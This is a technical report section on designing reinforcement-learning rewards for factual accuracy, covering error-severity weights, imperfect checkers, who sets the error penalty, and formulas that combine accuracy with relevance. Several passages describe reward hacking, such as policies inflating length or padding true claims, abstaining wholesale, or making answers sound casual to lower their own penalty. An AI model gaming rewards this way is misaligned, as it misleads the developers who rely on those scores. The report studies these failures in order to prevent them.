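Some false claims do more harm than others, but this report has so far used one number for all of them. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. The direction of an error can also matter, since overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it.

Machine translation has a worked-out way of scoring errors by severity, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error in a translation, give it a category and judge how serious it is. A major error may mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning. A minor one is noticeable but doesn't mislead. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used the scheme in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), with these weights:

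| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Text that isn't a translation of the source at all | 25 |

The weight of 5 for a major error comes from a test of ranking stability, not from a measurement of harm. The researchers fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and repeatedly resampled the test sentences to see how often each set of weights ranked the translation systems in the same order. The weights in the table gave the most stable rankings. That is a good reason to use them for comparing translation systems, but it is weak evidence of how many small mistakes a reader would accept to avoid one misleading sentence.

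The procedure applies to factual errors better than the numbers do. A labeller can mark a misspelt middle name as minor and a wrong drug dose as major, and the developer can then weight the two differently. When labellers compare responses instead, the penalty depends on how many of them recognise the error. Marking severity removes that dependence, but it requires labellers to know which errors are dangerous.

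MQM also gives no value to correct text, because the source determines what the translation has to contain. An assistant has no such source, and if a reward only deducted points for errors, an empty answer would get a perfect score. In translation, the weight of 25 partly covers this case by penalising a system that avoids errors by writing something unrelated. A developer who uses these weights for an assistant also has to decide how much a true claim is worth, because the weights have no meaning without that value. If a true claim is worth 1, the thresholds are 50% for a claim that could only be wrong in a minor way and 83% for one that could only be wrong in a major way.

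Many claims could contain either a minor or a major error. A date, for example, may be off by a day or by a century. λ is then the average penalty for the errors the policy might make, weighted by how likely each is. If three quarters of its mistakes about dates are minor and a quarter are major, λ is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and the threshold is 67%.

### When the checker makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the reward goes to claims that are actually true. In training, it goes to claims that pass a checker. Let s be the share of true claims that pass and f the share of false claims that pass. A claim that is true with probability p then passes with probability p × s + (1 − p) × f. Including it pays when this exceeds t, which happens when

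p > (t − f) / (s − f), where t = λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold falls when the checker passes false claims and rises when it rejects true ones. For a checker with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the two effects cancel at λ = 2. The middle columns below show the effects at other penalties.

| λ | Intended threshold | Actual threshold | λ that gives the intended threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 1.2 |
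| 3 | 75% | 79% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 100% | 4.9 |

In the bottom row, the policy only breaks even when it is certain. A true claim passes nine times out of ten and earns 1, and the tenth time it fails and loses 9. With any larger penalty, the policy does best to say nothing, even about things it knows perfectly well. In general, silence is always best when

λ > s / (1 − s)

The limit depends only on s, so catching more false claims doesn't raise it. A developer who wants a very strict policy needs a checker that almost never rejects a true claim; for example, the limit is 99 when s = 0.99.

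At the other extreme, if λ is below f / (1 − f), every guess raises the expected reward. With f = 0.2, this happens at any penalty below 0.25.

The last column comes from solving the formula for the penalty. To get an intended threshold T, the developer calculates t = f + T × (s − f) and sets λ to t / (1 − t). The corrected penalty always stays below the limit, because t is less than s as long as T is less than 1. The correction assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's confidence. In practice, well-known facts are probably easier both to recall and to verify, so the limit will be tightest for obscure facts.

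### What an audit of VeriScore implies

VeriScore, a checker from 2024, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited it on 300 claims in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of the researchers independently labelled each claim from the search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdict. They gave the same label to 203 claims. Among these, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

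These percentages aren't s and f. They start from the verdict and give the chance that it was right, whereas s starts from a true claim and gives the chance that it passes. Converting one into the other requires the share of claims that VeriScore accepts in normal use, and the audit doesn't provide that share, because Amatya and colleagues deliberately balanced their sample between accepted and rejected claims. Call the normal share a. True claims consist of 97% of those accepted and 35% of those rejected, which gives

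s = 0.97a / (0.97a + 0.35(1 − a))

Amatya and colleagues report real acceptance rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on biographies and on a set of general factual requests called Alpaca-Fact. Applying the formula to them, and its counterpart for f, gives:

| | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted per answer | 12.0 of 27.6 | 19.9 of 29.4 |
| True claims that pass (s) | 0.68 | 0.85 |
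| False claims that pass (f) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| λ above which silence is best | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| λ that gives a 75% threshold | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A developer who wanted a 75% threshold on biographies and set λ to 3, as the basic rule recommends, would exceed the limit and reward the model for saying nothing. The right setting is about 1. Without the reweighting, 3 would have seemed to be within the limit. VeriScore agreed with the two annotators on 84% of the 203 claims, which implies that it accepted about 60% of them. Using that share would put s at 0.81 and the limit at 4.2, which is twice the correct limit for biographies.

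These figures illustrate the method and aren't recommended settings. About 80 of the 203 claims were rejected, so from sampling error alone the 65% could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 75%, and the limit for biographies anywhere from 1.7 to 3.0. The calculation also applies the same two percentages to both kinds of request, although VeriScore may make different mistakes on each. And it leaves out claims the annotators disagreed on, which are probably the hardest to check.

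The limits are probably also too generous because the annotators judged whether the search results supported a claim, not whether it was true. They counted a claim as unsupported when the results didn't settle it, so if a true claim had no supporting page, the audit counted VeriScore's rejection of it as correct. The audit therefore measures how well VeriScore's verdicts match the search results, and a policy is still penalised for stating a true but poorly documented fact.

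The choice of evidence can matter more than how well the checker reads it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and hardly any of the others. If the claims with web support are true, a checker that relies on Wikipedia passes at most about two fifths of true claims. Its limit is then about 0.7, so even a penalty of 1 would make silence the best policy.

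One way to raise the limit is to apply the penalty only when the evidence contradicts a claim, and to give the claim 0 when the checker finds no evidence either way. The limit then becomes s divided by the share of true claims that the checker wrongly marks as contradicted. If 68% of true claims pass and 2% are wrongly marked, the limit rises from 2.1 to 34. However, this scheme doesn't penalise invented details that no web page contradicts, so the policy may learn to produce more of them.

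An older experiment seems to suggest that a more accurate checker isn't always worth having. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5 on the question-answering data that Wu, Hu and colleagues had collected. They used reward models of varying accuracy, from 64% to 77% for the factuality models. The policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting caused by the most accurate ones.

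The evidence for this is weak. Other reward models, not people, judged the answers, and the one for factuality was only 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best one used in training. Chen and colleagues also picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, so part of the advantage may be luck.

Even if the pattern is real, overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a checker that rewards and penalises claims. Two checkers can both be 80% accurate when half the claims are true, even if one passes 95% of true claims and 35% of false ones, and the other passes 65% and 5%. With λ = 1, the lenient checker sets the threshold at 25% and the strict one sets it at 75%. With λ = 3, the lenient checker sets it at 67%, and the strict one makes it best to say nothing. A developer could therefore replace a checker with a more accurate one and get a worse policy, because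 the new checker passes fewer true claims and nobody adjusted λ. Chen and colleagues don't report s and f separately, so their results can't show whether this happened in their experiment.

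## Who sets the penalty and whether it should vary with the question

The calculations above turn the harm from an error into a penalty, but somebody has to supply a figure for that harm. Labellers, the developer, subject experts and the person asking the question would often give different figures.

### Labellers

If nobody sets a penalty, it depends by default on labellers' overall preferences. There is a decent case for leaving it that way, because labellers are readers too, and when they judge a whole answer they take in things that nobody thought to score separately. A developer who overrides them may only be replacing their taste with her own.

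But labellers who miss an error haven't expressed a view about how much it matters. Someone who wants to defer to labellers can reply that the developer should help them notice errors, for instance by highlighting the errors, and then respect their choices.

Recording labellers' reasons also helps. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to pick the labeller's preferred answer, with a bonus when the model's critique matched the main points of the human one. Two small models predicted preferences more accurately with the bonus than without it. This training rewards a model for identifying the historical error that a human critic named, but the critique doesn't show how heavily to penalise that error.

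### A standard written by the developer

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for a stricter standard than users would demand. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could have recognised this. An evaluator would look only at what the system said, because tracing the harm from each statement takes a lot of work and some people never find out that a system misled them.

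Evans and colleagues argue against leaving accuracy to the market. They say that customers can't pay to avoid errors they don't detect, and that each developer has too little reason to fund research on truthful systems because the research benefits every developer. Some of the benefit also goes to people other than the customer, through greater trust in what AI systems say. Evans and colleagues compare this to corruption, which persists in many countries although customers would presumably prefer honest companies.

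The effect on other people changes the penalty directly. Suppose a right answer gives the reader one unit of benefit, while a wrong one does three units of harm to her and two to other people. If we count only her interests, λ is 3 and the threshold is 75%, but if we count everyone's, λ is 5 and the threshold rises to 83%.

One objection is that some falsehoods are useful, such as white lies and lies that protect someone's privacy. Evans and colleagues reply that a system can decline to comment, and that society could allow a few tightly controlled exceptions. A second objection is that people trust a more truthful assistant more, so they act on its remaining errors without checking. Evans and colleagues expect total harm to fall anyway, and recommend extra verification when the stakes are high. But if the museum visitor used to catch half of the assistant's mistakes and now trusts it enough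 to stop checking, her λ doubles. A developer may therefore need to raise the penalty as the assistant becomes more truthful.

The most serious objection is that political interests could capture the body that decides what is true, or that its early mistakes could become doctrine. Evans and colleagues would limit the standard to egregious untruths, let systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and avoid tying judges closely to precedent. This helps, but people also disagree about which claims are controversial enough to need a caveat. The problem is much smaller for dates and drug doses than for the effects of a minimum wage.

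None of this determines how large the penalty should be. Evans and colleagues say the acceptable risk of falsehood should vary with the context and with what AI systems can do. They also point out that a system that says nothing would satisfy the standard perfectly.

Developers' own documents also leave the size of the penalty open. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Schulman's reward and the version with a smaller loss for hedged errors both follow this order, but only the second ever makes hedging the best choice. Rewards that fit the ranking can therefore differ on whether they train a model to hedge.

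In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. These standards cover how Claude should express a belief it holds with 70% confidence, but not whether a 70% chance of being right is enough to justify answering.

### Domain experts

Experts can recognise dangerous errors that ordinary labellers miss. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, relies on this. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, positive or negative, divided by the total positive points available.

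These points imply a λ. If the right dose earns 4 points and a dangerous one loses 8, λ is 2 and the policy should state a dose only when it is more than 67% sure. But because the points are divided by the total of the positive criteria, the same error counts more on some questions than on others. An error worth −8 lowers the score by 40 percentage points if the positive criteria add up to 20, and by 20 if they add up to 40. If a developer used these scores as a reward, GRPO would cancel this difference, because it rescales rewards within each question.

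Physicians know what a wrong dose does to a patient, but they may not know how many readers would act on it without asking a pharmacist. A developer can ask the experts only how severe each error is, and estimate separately how often readers rely on such answers. Physicians also can't write a negative criterion for every false statement a model might invent, and a statement that no criterion covers goes unpenalised. The developer can address this by running a general factuality checker alongside the experts' criteria.

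### The user or the deploying business

The person asking usually knows best how much an error would matter to her. One person may ask about a train time out of curiosity, while another may ask because she has a flight to catch. A business that builds a product on the model also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether an employee will check each answer before a customer sees it.

But users rarely state a threshold, and a business isn't always harmed by its assistant's errors. A shop gains at the customer's expense when a confident false claim about a product leads to a sale. The developer could set a minimum penalty and let businesses and users raise it. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that a minimum standard might apply to all commercial uses, with different standards for legal information and television recommendations.

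### One penalty for two groups

Suppose two equally large groups use the same assistant. The first asks out of curiosity and has a λ of 1. The second puts the answers into legal documents and has a λ of 9. The developer can't tell them apart, so she trains the policy with the average penalty of 5, which sets the threshold at 83%.

| Chance of being right | Value of an answer, λ = 1 | Value of an answer, λ = 9 | Policy trained with λ = 5 |
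|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.4 | −2.0 | Abstains |
| 85% | +0.7 | −0.5 | Answers |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 | Answers |

The average penalty serves both groups badly. When the policy is between 50% and 83% confident, it stays silent with the curious users, who would gain from an answer. When it is between 83% and 90% confident, it gives the legal users answers that leave them worse off than silence would. If the policy's confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each group loses 44% of the benefit it would have got from a penalty set for it alone.

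Even so, 5 is the best single penalty here, provided that a right answer is worth the same to both groups. If the groups differ in size, the smaller one can do much worse. When nine users in ten are merely curious, the average penalty falls to 1.8 and the threshold to 64%. The policy then answers at 70% confidence, and each such answer leaves a legal user 2.0 worse off on average. A developer who wants to avoid this has to vary the penalty.

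### Weights written for each question

One way to vary the penalty with the question is to write a separate list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for each question. Accuracy can then carry most of the weight for a question about medicines and almost none for a birthday poem.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the weights during training. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a language model compares them in pairs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The answer with the higher weighted total wins. A clear win adds 2 to an answer's reward and a narrow win adds 1, while losses subtract the same amounts. The starting weights are either equal or predicted by GPT-4o.

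The adjustment moves weight towards criteria that the answers don't yet meet. Let P be the share of the available points that the current answers earn on a criterion, giving high-reward answers more influence. With the default setting, and leaving out a small constant, the rule is:

new weight ∝ starting weight × (1 − P)²

Huang and colleagues then rescale the weights so that their total stays the same.

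In three Qwen models of different sizes, continually adjusting the weights during training raised the average score across six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weighting. On HealthBench, which was used only for testing, the largest model scored 57.4 with adjusted weights and 56.0 with the best fixed weights. Calculating the new weights once and then freezing them removed the advantage on general tasks, so the gain seems to come from continual adjustment.

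This rule has a serious weakness when applied to factual errors. It sets weights by how often the answers fall short, regardless of how much harm each failure does. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to accuracy and to including an example, and the current answers score 9 out of 10 on accuracy and 5 out of 10 on the example. The factors are 0.01 and 0.25, so accuracy drops from half of the total weight to about 4%. If the remaining inaccuracies are rare but dangerous, training then does almost nothing to correct them.

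The adjustment also weakens the influence of whoever wrote the weights. Huang and colleagues found that equal weights and GPT-4o's weights became very similar after adjustment, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (identical proportions would give 1). They present this as robustness, which is reasonable when the starting weights are rough guesses. If physicians chose the weights to reflect harm, the developer should probably exempt accuracy from the adjustment. Since no comparison can lower an answer's score by more than 2 points, even a very large weight on a dangerous error can at most make the answer clearly lose every comparison.

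### Weights inferred for each user

Few people could say what weight they put on accuracy, but they can choose between two answers. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that infers a user's weights from such choices. It starts by treating every set of weights that adds up to 1 as equally likely. After each choice, it lowers the probability of the weights that would have led to the opposite choice, but doesn't rule them out, because people make mistakes.

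If accuracy and style are the only qualities being weighed, the first pair might contain one answer that is more accurate by exactly as much as the other is better written. A user who picks the accurate answer probably gives accuracy more than half the weight. If the method allows for a 10% chance of a mistaken choice, the probability it assigns to that conclusion rises from 50% to 90%. The next pair should again split the probability evenly, so it should test whether the weight on accuracy is above or below 0.72.

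Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users of a chat assistant and of tools that summarise text. Answers personalised with its estimates beat answers personalised with three simpler methods in 76% to 84% of comparisons. With four qualities to weigh, the estimates settled within 40 choices for a user who made some mistakes.

However, the simulated users could see the true score of every quality. A real user who doesn't notice a false claim will pick the livelier answer, and the method will give accuracy a low weight for her. The next answers will contain more errors that she doesn't notice. Oh and colleagues also assume that each user has one fixed set of weights, although the same person may want a guess about a film and a careful answer about a prescription.

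### A confidence target stated in the prompt

The third method trains a single policy to follow a confidence threshold that the user writes into the prompt. The curious users would ask for 50% and the legal users for 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) draws a target t at random for each training question and sets the penalty to λ = t / (1 − t).

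An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same reward and produced a policy that ignored the target. He et al. attribute this to the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses to a question. Suppose a group has eight responses, four of them wrong answers and four abstentions. An abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 50% or −9 with a target of 90%. GRPO rescales the rewards to −1 and +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

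Without the division by the standard deviation, the results are ±0.5 for the lower target and ±4.5 for the higher one, so the policy can learn the difference. But questions with high targets then dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward by a factor that shrinks as the target rises. At full strength the factor is 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The ratio of loss to gain is still λ, so the threshold doesn't change. They phase the factor in gradually because the policy couldn't tell targets apart when the factor was at full strength from the start, and the abstention rate swung sharply without it.

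A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did learn to follow the accuracy target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% target.

The results were much worse on obscure facts. For each target t, He and colleagues score a right answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, then average over targets from 0% to 90%. Their trained 30-billion-parameter model scored +0.26 on all the benchmarks pooled, which include mathematics and science, but −0.13 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. The training helped on SimpleQA-Verified, where a comparison model that never learned to abstain scored −0.31, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.

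The training data may explain part of this gap. It consisted of mathematics problems and questions with reference passages, some of which lacked the relevant evidence. Neither teaches a model to judge how well it remembers a fact. He and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. They tested only short answers, so their results don't show whether a policy could apply a target to each claim in a long answer.

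They compared their method with one that makes the model report its confidence and has a separate program withhold answers when that confidence is below the target. For the larger models, the trade-off between errors and questions answered was about the same with both methods. Putting the target in the prompt allowed finer control, because the confidence-reporting model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1.

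### Misjudging the stakes

If users don't state a target, the developer has to guess the stakes from the question. Sorting questions by subject catches the obvious cases but can miss others. For example, "Is grapefruit fine at breakfast?" looks like a question about food, but for someone taking certain statins it is about drug interactions.

The two-group numbers show how costly such mistakes are. At 70% confidence, answering a high-stakes question as if it were an ordinary one loses 2.0, while staying silent on an ordinary question gives up only 0.4. If q is the chance that the stakes are high, answering pays when

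0.4 × (1 − q) > 2.0 × q, which is the same as q < 1/6

At this level of confidence, the policy should abstain if there is more than a 17% chance that the question is high-stakes. The developer can use the expected penalty instead of sorting questions into two classes. Here that penalty is 1 + 8q, where q is the probability that the question is high-stakes, so a 25% chance gives a λ of 3. The estimate of q should come from the question and the conversation before it, not from the answer, or the policy could lower its own penalty by making a serious answer sound casual.

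### Letting users switch accuracy off

In the system that He and colleagues trained, a target of 0% means the model has to answer. A wrong answer is then penalised no more than an abstention, so every guess is worth making. With that setting, their larger model answered 8.3% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly and got about eleven in twelve wrong.

Someone who asks who painted a picture may be happy with a guess, provided she knows it is one. The danger is greater when one person sets the target and another reads the answer, as when a shop sets a low target for its sales assistant and customers never see it. A developer can reduce this risk by letting businesses raise the target but not lower it, and by letting readers lower it for themselves only if the assistant labels its guesses. Evans and colleagues propose a similar rule for fiction, which lets a system tell an untrue story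 if it first says the story is untrue. The warning covers only that story.

A minimum written into the prompt may not hold, because the model has to weigh it against other instructions there. A separate program that withholds low-confidence answers is harder to override, but it works only if the model's reported confidence is reliable.

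## Ways of combining factual accuracy with relevance, length and style

Once a developer has decided what an error should cost, she still has to put that cost into a formula with the other scores. The choice of formula can change the result more than the size of the penalty does. Take four answers to the same question:

| Answer | True claims (F) | False claims (E) | Relevance (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
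| A: detailed, with two errors | 8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B: short and sound | 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C: long, accurate and mostly off topic | 12 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D: an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Most readers would want A or B, depending on how much the two errors matter to them, and hardly anyone would want C. Here are the scores under four rules, counting D's precision as 0 because it makes no claims:

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Winner |
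|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1F + u − 0.1E | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.1F + u − 0.5E | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | C |
| Precision × u | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| u if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B |

### Weighted sums

The first two rows use the same weighted sum, 0.1F + u − wE, with different values of w. A scores 1.7 − 2w, B scores 1.0 and C scores 1.4, so A ranks first when w is below 0.15 and C ranks first when w is above 0.15.

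A heavier penalty can't help B against C, because neither contains an error. C wins because its nine extra true claims add 0.9 to its score, more than the 0.5 it loses on relevance. If each true claim added less than about 0.056, B would overtake C. At 0.05 per true claim, B ranks first once w exceeds 0.225. A developer who raises the error penalty and starts getting accurate but rambling answers should therefore check the reward for detail before changing the penalty again.

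In a weighted sum, each term adds to the reward regardless of the others, so training can raise the terms that are easier to earn while accuracy falls. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an example from a small model that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward combined a score for matching the reference answer with a score for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the reward settled near 0.50 and the score for using the passages reached about 88%.

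Output length then grew out of control, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse. Verma concludes that the form of the reward is at fault and that changing the weights only moves the problem. This is slightly overstated, because a correct answer will always outscore a wrong one if correctness earns more than all the other terms together can gain or lose. But on questions the policy can't answer, the easier terms are the only ones it can improve, whatever the weights.

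The figures are also rough. Two later evaluations of another of Verma's models, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a wider gap than the fall in accuracy during the run.

### Ratios

Precision on its own, F / T with T as the number of all claims, gives a perfect score to an answer that makes one safe claim. A common repair is to add one to the denominator:

score = F / (T + 1)

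An answer with one true claim now scores 0.5, and one with nine true claims scores 0.9. The formula also sets a confidence threshold, although it contains no explicit penalty. If the policy adds a claim that is true with probability p, the expected score becomes (F + p) / (T + 2). This is an improvement when

(F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), which is the same as p > F / (T + 1)

The right-hand side is the answer's current score, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds that score. For an answer with nine claims, a tenth must be more than 90% likely to be true if all nine are true, but only more than 30% likely if three are. These thresholds correspond to fixed error penalties of λ = 9 and λ = 0.43, respectively.

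This has the unwelcome effect that the policy can leave out a claim on a familiar subject but include a less certain one on an obscure subject. Suppose that the policy's five best claims on a familiar subject are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% likely to be true. After four of them the expected score is 0.67, so the policy should leave out the fifth, which is 60% likely. On an obscure subject, its best claims are 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% likely. After two of them the expected score is 0.37, so it should include the third, which is only 40% likely.

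The ratio never scores abstention above answering either. An empty answer scores 0, so making a first claim raises the expected score however unlikely the claim is to be true. The ratio also doesn't measure relevance, so C gets the highest score of the four answers, 0.92. A developer who uses it has to add or multiply in a term for relevance, and another term if she wants the policy to admit ignorance.

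### Pass/fail rules

A pass/fail rule gives an answer its relevance score if it contains no errors and nothing otherwise. It is the only rule in the table that picks B, but it becomes very harsh as answers get longer. If 20 independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 50 claims, the chance is 8%. The checker's mistakes compound in the same way. If it passes 85% of true claims, an answer with ten claims, all true, passes 20% of the time.

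Suppose the existing claims are all true and a new claim, which is true with probability p, would raise relevance from u to u′. Adding it increases the expected reward when p > u / u′. If relevance would go from 0.7 to 0.8, the claim has to be more than 87.5% likely to be true, which is equivalent to a λ of 7. A claim that adds nothing to relevance never increases the expected reward, so the policy does best with short answers.

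Once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower its score. A scores 0 despite its eight true claims, less than the abstention and the same as an entirely false answer. This also reduces the training signal, because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer makes 50 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, more than half of all groups of eight will contain no answer that passes and so will provide no signal.

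Allowing one error raises the pass rate for a response with 20 claims from 36% to 74%. But the first error then carries no penalty, so the policy can use that allowance to include a guess.

### Products and gates

Multiplying precision by relevance avoids the worst result of the weighted sum, since C can't make up for low relevance with more true claims. A beats B by only 0.72 to 0.70, though, and the developer may want accuracy to count for more. In a product, the weight is an exponent:

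score = precisionᵏ × relevance

B scores higher than A once k exceeds about 1.13, and C doesn't score highest at any positive k. The logarithm of the score is a weighted sum of log precision and log relevance, so k determines what percentage change in one offsets a given percentage change in the other. With k = 1, a rise of about 11% in relevance offsets a 10% relative fall in precision.

When the component scores are multiplied, how much an error lowers the total depends on the rest of the answer. Removing one false claim from A raises its precision from 80% to 89% and its score by 0.08. If A's relevance were 0.2, the same correction would add only 0.018. Improving accuracy therefore earns little reward while answers are off topic, as does improving relevance while they are mostly false. A policy that starts out bad at both may learn slowly.

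A gate works like a product but applies only to the secondary terms. After the failure with the weighted sum, Verma used this reward, in which c is the match with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula:

reward = c + c × σ(c) × (all the other terms)

The multiplier c × σ(c) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one, so a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for its use of the retrieved passages. In a later comparison, the same agent trained without the multiplier kept learning for longer than one rewarded only for correctness, but it did worse than the version trained with the multiplier.

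If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the other terms have no effect. Verma recommends training on good examples first or giving partial credit in that case. A shut gate also removes any penalties behind it, so a dozen needless searches don't lower the reward for a wrong answer. For agents that carry out tasks on websites, Verma leaves penalties for unsafe and malformed actions outside the gate. A developer should do the same with the penalty for false claims, because otherwise it won't apply to the worst answers.

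Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a gate in commercial use. Their model, SearchLLM, writes the answers in the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They warn that under a plain weighted sum the model exploits the scores that are easiest to raise, such as length, at the expense of factual consistency. They therefore treat factual grounding, basic quality and correct format as minimum requirements, and multiply them by a weighted average of softer qualities such as richness and brevity:

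reward = G × weighted average of the softer scores

Here G is the geometric mean of (s + δ) / (1 + δ) over the minimum requirements, where s is the score on each requirement and δ is a small number that keeps a single score of zero from making training unstable.

The geometric mean makes this gate penalise a failed requirement much less than it appears to. Suppose δ is 0.01 and an answer scores perfectly on two of three requirements but 0 for factual grounding. G is then 0.21, so the answer keeps about a fifth of its reward. With nine perfect scores out of ten requirements, it keeps 63%. Each added requirement weakens the existing ones, but the developer can protect factual grounding by raising it to a higher power or moving it outside the mean.

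In a live test on RedNote, SearchLLM raised the platform's measure of useful reading by 1.03% and cut repeat searches by 2.81%. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

### A cap on the error rate

Some developers find it easier to say how many errors they will tolerate than what each one costs. Constrained RLHF lets them do this. The policy maximises the other scores while its average number of errors stays below a cap, and an automatic rule adjusts the penalty during training:

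new penalty = old penalty + step size × (observed errors − cap)

The penalty can't go below zero. If the cap is 0.5 errors per answer, the step size is 0.1 and the latest batch averages 0.9 errors, the penalty rises by 0.04. If the next batch averages 0.3, it falls by 0.02.

Among the four answers, A earns 1.7 before any penalty for errors and has two errors, while C earns 1.4 and has none. If errors are capped at an average of 0.5 per answer, the best policy writes A a quarter of the time and C the rest. Only a penalty of 0.15 per error allows this mixture, because it makes A and C tie. Just below 0.15 the policy should always write A, and just above it should always write C, so the penalty may swing back and forth around 0.15 without settling. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*,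 say that constrained methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

B doesn't win here either, because the cap changes only the penalty and leaves the reward for detail as it was.

The final penalty is still useful. A value of 0.15 means that allowing one more error would raise the score for the other qualities by 0.15. If the developer estimates the harm of an error at 0.5, her cap is too loose.

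A cap on the average also does not control where the errors fall. The policy can meet it with perfect answers about capital cities and several errors in each answer about medicines. Separate caps for different kinds of question reduce this problem. If the cap applies to the share of false claims, the policy can also meet it by adding trivial true ones. A relevance score that penalises padding reduces this.

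### Diminishing returns for detail

The weighted sum chose C because the twelfth true claim earned as much as the first. A saturating transform makes each further claim worth less. Replacing 0.1F with 0.3 × ln(1 + F) gives:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 1.56 − 2w |
| B | 1.12 |
| C | 0.97 |
| D | 0.10 |

B now scores higher when w exceeds 0.22. The confidence threshold also rises with the number of true claims already in the answer. With w = 0.25, a fourth true claim adds 0.067 to the score, so a claim at that point must be at least 79% likely to be true to raise the expected score. A thirteenth adds 0.022, which raises the threshold to 92%. Earlier false claims don't change the threshold, whereas under the ratio they lower it.

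Applying the same saturating transform to errors does harm. If the penalty is w × (1 − e^(−E)), where E is the number of errors, the first error adds 63% of w and the fifth adds about 1%, so the penalty barely discourages further errors once an answer contains several. Flattening a factuality score near the top is also risky, because 98% precision then gets nearly the same reward as 100%, and the remaining 2% may contain the dangerous errors. The transform is safest for qualities that readers can have enough of, such as detail and polish.

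### Weights fitted from data

A developer can also let data choose the weights. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. NVIDIA trained reward models to predict the ratings and published weights for combining them into one score:

| Attribute | Reward model based on Llama 3 70B | Reward model based on Nemotron-4 340B |
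|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Correctness counts 1.2 times as much as helpfulness in the first model and 2.5 times as much in the second. Errors do the same harm whichever model scores them, so at least one of these ratios must reflect something other than that harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *ENCORE* that the weights came from a search for the best results on a benchmark, and warn that this risks leaking the test into the reward. Correctness in HelpSteer2 also covers missing facts, so its weight isn't purely a penalty for errors.

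A more basic problem with fitting the weights to overall preferences is that it brings back the labellers' own weighting. However accurate the separate factuality score is, the fit gives it only as much weight as the labellers gave to factual accuracy.

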